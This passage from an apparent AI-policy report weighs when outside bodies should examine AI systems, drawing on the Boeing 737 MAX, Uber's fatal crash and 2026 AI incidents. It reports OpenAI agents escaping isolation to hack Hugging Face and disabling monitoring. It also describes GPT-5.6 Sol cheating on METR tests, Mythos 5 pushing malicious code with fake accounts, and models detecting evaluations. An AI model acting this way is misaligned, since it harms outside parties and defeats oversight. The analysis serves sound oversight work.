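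A developer can shorten tests without being reckless. Suppose each week of testing costs it $20 million in lost sales, while the first week reduces expected public harm by $200 million and each later week reduces it by half as much as the week before.

| Week of testing | Harm prevented | Developer's share, if it bears a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 million | $50 million |
| 2 | $100 million | $25 million |
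| 3 | $50 million | $12.5 million |
| 4 | $25 million | $6.25 million |
| 5 | $12.5 million | $3.1 million |

If the lost sales are a real loss to society, testing is worthwhile for four weeks, but a developer that expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm will stop after two. If a competitor is about to launch and each week of delay would also lose the developer $40 million in sales to that competitor, the developer's weekly cost rises from $20 million to $60 million, and it would prefer not to test at all. The public still needs four weeks of testing, because the extra $40 million only moves from one company to another. Deferring to the developer's timetable is therefore least reliable when competition is fiercest, even if everyone at the company is honest and competent.

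### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have long delegated much of their work to manufacturers. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf. This system generally served passengers well, but it failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

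Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, when Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient version of its A320. The House of Representatives' transport committee describes the pressure to catch up in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Managers put a countdown clock in a conference room. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training for the MAX, so anything that looked like a new system could be expensive.

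One such system was MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing originally designed it to operate only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when two different kinds of measurement agreed, and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In March 2016, after test flights had shown poor handling at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. It could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and act repeatedly, and a single faulty sensor could set it off. That same month, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

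In a 2020 timeline of the certification, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA test pilots knew about the change but key engineers and the people deciding on pilot training did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents explaining it. Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the work to Boeing's authorised staff, from 28 of 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the authorised staff who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

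On both fatal flights, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA told pilots how to respond but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened before that software was ready. The FAA deferred to Boeing's timetable twice, once before certification and once after the agency had evidence of a fatal fault.

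The FAA has used delegation for decades, during which flying became remarkably safe, so its defenders are right that the case does not condemn delegation in general. It does show how delegation can fail when a manufacturer is in a hurry and changes something important late. The FAA also had powers that most AI oversight bodies lack, including the power to refuse certification, but these did not help because the right officials did not know what to ask about.

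The AI equivalent of the MCAS change is a developer retraining a model or giving it new tools after the evaluators have finished. People who spoke to the Financial Times complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released. OpenAI answered that the versions were "basically identical". Boeing had also treated MCAS as a small change to an existing system. An oversight body cannot judge whether a late change is small if the developer alone decides what to report.

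Congress tightened the system in December 2020. Boeing still does much of the work, but manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command. Before it delegates approval of a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

### Anthropic's delay

One developer has also slowed its own work. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model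 for research into making models more capable.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, although no law required it to and no American regulator could have reviewed that stage at the time. The delay counts against the view that competition will always push a developer towards the shortest timetable, and it supports the claim that people inside a company may see a reason to stop before outsiders do. A body that insisted on examining the model just before release would have had no opinion about whether pretraining should start in December or January.

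The benefit to the rest of the world may be small. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of rapid AI progress, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate rests on many uncertain assumptions. It also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out the main benefit Anthropic hoped for, which was time to make weights harder to steal. That could be valuable even if the delay did not postpone anything.

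The 14-day wait is more promising as a model for oversight, because it leaves time for someone to examine a finished system before the company uses it to build the next one. An outside evaluator could work during those two weeks with little extra burden on the developer. But Anthropic can shorten the wait or drop it, and outsiders would have trouble telling if it did. A company will be most tempted to do this when it is falling behind a rival.

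### When deference is reasonable

Deference makes most sense when little can go wrong before the date the developer chooses. Review of a modest update to a model that evaluators have already studied can wait until the company says it is ready, provided the update runs on the developer's own servers and is easy to withdraw. Review cannot wait that long if a model has a new ability to break into computers and staff have been giving it access to real systems for weeks. OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026, before its models broke into Hugging Face, were about testing, and a timetable built around release would not yet have brought in any outsider.

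Even if the developer chooses the starting date, moving the launch should not shorten the examination. The simplest way to ensure this is to start the examination period, say 30 days, when evaluators receive working access to the model, and to let the developer launch once it ends. A developer that wanted to launch earlier would then have to grant access earlier. For models that may never be released, the same period could start when widespread internal use begins.

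The developer should also have to report substantial changes made after the examination begins, and the evaluators should decide whether to repeat any tests. Someone outside the company should be able to check those reports against its records, since the FAA's experience shows how much can depend on one omitted change. The same minimum period should apply to direct competitors, because in the worked example a developer loses $40 million a week to its rival only if the rival can launch without waiting.

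An evaluator without legal power may have to accept worse terms than these. It can still publish how long it had, which version it examined and what the developer refused to show it, so that readers do not mistake a hurried test for a thorough one.

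## Does serious harm begin before release?

People who would wait until a system is in use, or review it just before release, assume that it will do little serious harm before then. METR warned in 2025 that this assumption might be wrong, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. OpenAI says the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the models had reached five customer datasets, but no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use. Nobody was hurt, but the break-in lasted days and affected a company that had no part in the tests. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible.

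### Ten weeks at OpenAI

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep them off the internet.

The first signs of trouble appeared in May, while OpenAI was training new research models. Agents, which are copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks, were leaving messages for one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and some got onto the internet. An internal team noticed this in late May. On 27 June a security alert went off during a test. On-call staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The next day OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of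 the service. OpenAI shut it down and began closing the gaps it had found, then resumed testing on 7 July.

The agents regained internet access the following day, and from 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected this with Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, a prototype that a few of its staff had used for research.

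OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the people leading the response on 5 July did not understand what the other team had seen in May. They were repairing a faulty service, but the larger problem was that their models had repeatedly escaped isolation. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew exactly what to look for when it made this claim.

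### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices on behalf of the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, and think these covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

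OpenAI chose the dates the independent firms could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of whether staff had good reason to let the test continue on 27 June or to restart it on 7 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that this account omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

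The investigators could not question the prototype because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also had far too much text to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. Still, OpenAI gave them unusually good access and twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. An oversight body with legal powers could have chosen the dates itself and started with 27 June.

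### Who could have acted, and when

Liability was already in place in June, but the staff on call did not stop the test, apparently because they did not see the danger.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company's disclosure. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It accuses the company of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. OpenAI answers that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging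 Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The complaint also says that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face, while OpenAI says that its own alert led it to contact Hugging Face.

California is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits the company made from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. OpenAI has acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for a company of its size. A court might instead count the people OpenAI misled, which could make the total very large, but in either case the lawsuit can affect only future tests.

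A release review would never have covered the prototype, because OpenAI had no plan to release it. Some officials nevertheless saw the case as a release. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, though OpenAI had not offered it to anyone.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents, had reportedly passed the US government's informal review by 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet. But the version meant for customers had safeguards that the tests left out. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its public set-up could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems. A reviewer could therefore have been right to approve the public version even while the test version was misbehaving.

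Release reviews also depend on tests like the one that went wrong. Developers test a model's hacking ability without safeguards to decide which ones the public version needs. A law that requires more of these tests will create more chances for a model to escape, unless someone also checks where developers run them.

An audit might have worked, depending on what the auditor looked for. About 46 days passed between the internal team's discovery and the attack on Hugging Face. An auditor who came once a year, on a random day, would have had about a one in eight chance of arriving in that period, and one who came every three months about an even chance. But the underlying weakness was older. OpenAI had checked its models' written reasoning mainly when staff used them for coding, and much less in research. An auditor who asked which tests nobody was monitoring could have found this in January,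 but might still have accepted that isolation was enough, as OpenAI did.

Even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's threshold, so a duty to report incidents would have helped only if it covered more than that law does. Whitford (2026), in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, says the challenge for American lawmakers is serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent risk of catastrophe. If a broader law had covered the early warnings, its reporting deadline would have mattered a great deal.

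| Warning | Report due within 24 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and internet access, about 26 May | 27 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Security alert, 27 June | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Loss of control over the service, 5 July | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |

Under a 15-day deadline for reporting the June alert, OpenAI could have filed on time while the attack was still under way. A shorter deadline alone would not have been enough, because the staff on call did not think the alert was serious. A rule could leave less to their judgement by naming the events that must be reported, such as any case of a model reaching the internet during a test that is supposed to be isolated.

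An oversight body that could order a hold would have had its best chance to do so between 5 and 11 July. OpenAI had already stopped the tests, so the body would only have had to keep them stopped until the company explained what had happened and whether anyone had seen anything similar before. Asking about earlier incidents might have brought the May discovery to light. Even a report on 8 July would have left three days to act. Stopping the test on 27 June would have been harder to justify, since an outsider would have had to overrule the engineers because of a single alert.

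A week's delay to a test would have been minor compared with the pauses OpenAI later made voluntarily. The newsletter thezvi quotes the journalist Alex Heath, who reported that the company paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. But an oversight body would also have needed prompt reports to stop the tests in time.

### Other incidents in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was one of many cases. By mid-October OpenAI had described 19 incidents on a public page. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most dated from May or June, though months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, which happened on 26 June but which OpenAI did not discover until September, a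 model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency.

Some of the problems came from models that OpenAI was already using internally. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI said in October that agents in internal deployment had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. Anthropic's models also broke out of security tests and into other companies' systems, which supports OpenAI's claim that it is not the only company with this problem.

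After a report exposed an earlier incident involving a wiki, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour in training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It then published its own voluntary rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. By November, the company had disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to California's investigators.

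### The death of Elaine Herzberg

In the car industry, a product still being tested has killed a member of the public. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. A test driver was at the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake.

The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew in each car from two people to one. The driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her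 inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing the risks badly and supervising its drivers poorly, and Arizona for insufficient oversight.

Arizona had not required a company to get a special permit or show how it would keep a test safe, as long as a licensed driver was on board. The federal road-safety agency invited developers to submit voluntary safety assessments, but Uber had not submitted one. California did require a permit. When Uber refused to get one in December 2016, California cancelled the registration of Uber's 16 test cars, and the company took them to Arizona, where the governor welcomed it.

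A permit requirement like California's might not have saved Herzberg, because California did not itself check whether a car could recognise pedestrians. The NTSB wanted Arizona to go further than California and have experts review each company's plan for managing the risks before the company began testing. A reviewer could have asked what would stop the car if the driver looked away.

Uber and OpenAI each switched off a safeguard for a test and relied too heavily on another barrier. An outsider could have examined either arrangement without knowing whether the product was nearly finished. But Uber's cars were on public roads, where anyone could see them, and Arizona's governor suspended the tests eight days after Herzberg's death. No regulator was watching OpenAI's test, and Hugging Face had to deal with the attack that came from it.

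### Harms that need many users

Other harms appear only when large numbers of people use a system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI later said that its own tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

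Several lawsuits allege much worse harm after release. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes claims of wrongful death and assisted suicide on behalf of teenagers and adults who used GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that Florida sued in June, accusing OpenAI of hiding serious risks. Boone counted at least eight states that had lawsuits over harm to users by November. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. The courts have not decided most of these claims, but if even a few are true, ChatGPT has done far worse harm since its release than any test incident OpenAI has disclosed.

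Some harms are hard to detect before release partly because they are rare. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was more than a million people a week, though the figure does not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 users would include only one or two such people. Developers can write test conversations for dangers they have thought of, but they cannot easily reproduce months of conversation with someone who is becoming increasingly unwell.

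Some harms also depend on what users decide to do. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimates that people used Grok to make about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The harm began only when people used the image tool, but a reviewer could easily have predicted it before the tool became available. Many of the lawsuits similarly claim that OpenAI ignored warnings raised before release. Oversight bodies may therefore have reason to look for a harm before release even if it would appear only in wide use.

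### What the incident records leave out

Public records can't show how much of the harm from AI occurs before release. Internal models leave few public traces, and OpenAI often failed to notice its own incidents for months.

The count also depends on which companies are candid. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* took 21 cases from recent Anthropic safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post, and METR warns that much worse incidents may have gone unreported or undetected. OpenAI's later admission of more than 80 cases suggests that Anthropic's count was higher mainly because it published more. Labels are also a problem. *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as a "hazard", meaning that no harm has happened yet, although it also says that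 the agents hacked other companies.

Suppose the public record contains 30 harmful incidents from before release and 300 from after it, so 9% came before. If outsiders hear about a third of pre-release incidents and half of post-release ones, the true numbers are 90 and 600, and the pre-release share is 13%. If they hear about only one in 20 pre-release incidents and still half of post-release ones, there were 600 of each, and the share is 50%. Nobody knows which scenario is closer to the truth. Even a complete count would give a stolen dataset the same weight as a death unless someone also graded the severity of each harm.

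The records show that a model can harm outsiders before release, since one confirmed case is enough to prove it. To estimate how often this happens, an oversight body would need developers to report the incidents they found, how many tests they ran, and how many of those tests they monitored. Otherwise, the company that monitors its models most closely will appear to have the most dangerous ones.

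## How much can an examination of an unfinished system show?

Incident reports describe what models have already done, so an oversight body that wants to step in before an incident has to rely on forecasts and tests, and it needs to know how far to trust them. An evaluator may want to know what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what will happen when many people use it, and each of these becomes measurable at a different stage.

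Evaluators can start to measure capability during pretraining by testing the snapshots that developers save. The results are rough until post-training has taught the model to follow instructions. Solving a problem shows that a snapshot has the ability to do so, but failing is less conclusive because a better prompt might have worked.

A model's tendencies depend largely on post-training, so evaluators can say little about them until post-training is well under way. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. One was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The institute found no confirmed sabotage, but that snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in some of the research. Anthropic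 could still have changed the snapshot's behaviour before release, so these results may not apply to the released model.

The effects of wide use mostly become measurable only after release, once enough people have used the model for long enough.

### Forecasts before training

Before paying for a large training run, developers usually predict the model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the token that came next a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity. A loss of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

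To make the forecast, the developer trains a series of small models and fits a curve such as

loss = *a* × *C*^(−*b*) + *c*,

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer added. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company used a curve of this kind to predict GPT-4's loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The report acknowledged that some abilities were still hard to predict.

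Forecasts that extend the trend from past models can be badly wrong. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the company's loss measurements for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A forecast made in February by extending the earlier trend would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02 over the next nine months. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

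A curve fitted to one way of training cannot predict when the developer will find a better one, so the break does not show that small training runs are useless for forecasting. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*), thinks public information largely explains the jump. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If that is right, OpenAI's staff could have seen the jump coming when outsiders could not. An oversight body should therefore ask for the developer's own forecast and the small runs behind it.

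Small runs can mislead the developer too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that some improvements in training help little at small scale and a great deal at large scale. In Davidson's made-up example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph of OpenAI's data is an artefact of measurement. The newsletter doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

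Even a perfect forecast of loss would leave out much of what an evaluator wants to know. Pachocki expects major new abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but he writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be", and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. An oversight body also can't easily compare two companies' loss figures. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its average loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.56.

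### How a test goes out of date

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything the developer does after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that, in OpenAI's data, pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An oversight body that watched only pretraining loss would have seen little reason for concern during a period of rapid progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit on development.

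Test results also depend on the tools and computing power a model is given. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time developers began to use more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power while they answered. One of its four measures, based on a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may not have focused on such conditions. An evaluator who tested an early version under similar limits could badly underestimate what the same model would do in a product that gave it more tools and computing power.

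A little extra training can also change how easy a model is to examine. Evaluators often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it acted as it did. In research listed in METR's *Notes*, METR fine-tuned four reasoning models on small sets of examples that required them to follow instructions about what to write in their reasoning. On a different set of tasks, the models' average success rate at controlling their reasoning rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, though most attempts still failed.

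A test of an early version can establish a minimum level of ability but not a maximum. To keep the results useful, an evaluator can repeat the same tests on each important version, then retest the old version with any new tools. If the old version improves as much as the new one did, the change came from the tools, and every other model that can use them is worth retesting.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the trouble with cheating

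Waiting for the finished model avoids the problem of changing versions, but late tests can fail in other ways. In June 2026, METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol before its public launch. METR had access to the final version, a version without some of the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning.

METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

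GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests would check. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
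|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most for an estimate this high. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It still judged that the model's programming and research abilities were not far beyond those of its rivals, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. That judgement may well have been right, but METR based it on OpenAI's own benchmark scores and the long-term trend in capabilities, so its independent test contributed little.

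The spoiled test did provide good evidence about the model's tendencies, since nobody had asked it to cheat. METR even found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could notice and report open misbehaviour, it would probably notice worse misbehaviour too. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It wrote that whether a model had done so was "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking would require deep access to the company's systems.

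METR published these findings on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It had praised OpenAI's monitoring of internal deployment, but the attack came from research tests, which OpenAI was watching less closely. An evaluator who examines only the model can easily miss a gap in monitoring like this one.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI saw cheating in cybersecurity tests of every frontier model it examined, and that the models rarely admitted it. AISI treats its counts as minimums because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

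### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness causes a different problem, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

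That figure alone does not show that the model could tell tests from real work, because an evaluator also needs to know how often the model suspects a test when there isn't one. Suppose half of its tasks are tests. If it also suspects a test in 90% of its ordinary jobs, its suspicion is right only 52% of the time and is almost useless as a clue. If it suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary jobs, its suspicion is right 95% of the time.

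Other research suggests that models do pick up real clues. In November 2026 METR compared 19 tests of whether a model behaves as intended with 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or because they recognised a planted temptation. Better design can help. For their earlier study of sabotage, in April, Souly and colleagues built simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use, though those models were older than the ones in METR's comparison.

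A model's awareness of being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. During behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), this awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

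An examination could make an unfinished system look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive model could behave well when it recognises a test and differently in use. But in a July 2026 test, Mythos 5 behaved badly while often reasoning that its targets were simulated. AISI had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

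The model's belief that its targets were simulated was a poor excuse for attacking them. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

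Evaluators can alter a model's internal activity to make it less likely to treat the situation as a test, then run the test again. If it misbehaves more often, the original result was too favourable. Apollo Research notes that evaluators did something similar with Mythos Preview. Outsiders can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

### Rare failures and wide use

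Even a perfectly honest model can pass a large set of tests and still fail often in use. If it fails with probability *p* each time, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*.

With 3,000 tests and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests cannot rule out as many as 1,000 failures in a million uses.

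| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of 300 scenarios, and the model always treats the versions of a scenario alike, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300. And if the model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, more tests of the same kind will not show how it behaves in real use.

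Anthropic's search for past break-ins by its own models shows how much the choice of tests can matter. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, or one in 47,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a case from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four cases, or one in 120 million. The second rate looks far safer mainly because the larger collection included so many ordinary tasks. The cases were also not independent, since all four happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a faulty set-up had connected the model to the internet.

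Wide use can also show that a test measured the wrong thing. Early in 2025, AI coding tools were already on sale and doing well in programming tests. METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects and could use AI for only some tasks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was making them faster. When METR gave an AI agent a small set of the same tasks, its code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the developers also needed code they could accept into their projects.

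METR's trial found a lack of benefit rather than a danger, and METR cautions that the result applies only to early-2025 tools in one setting. Tests can also miss dangers because they cover only limited conditions, as happened with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Grounds for a hold

Clear evidence of dangerous behaviour deserves more weight than a clean result. An oversight body has good reason to order a hold if an evaluator has seen even an unfinished model do something dangerous and the safeguards planned for the next stage would not contain it. Later training may discourage the model from using a dangerous ability, but someone who stole the weights could often restore that ability.

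The hold should cover the activity that creates the danger. Mythos 5 failed in 9 of the test's 43 runs, a rate of 21% (95% confidence interval roughly 10% to 36%). That was reason enough to stop running the test with an open internet connection, as AISI has since done, but not to stop all work on the model, because the rate might be much lower in ordinary use with the safeguards on.

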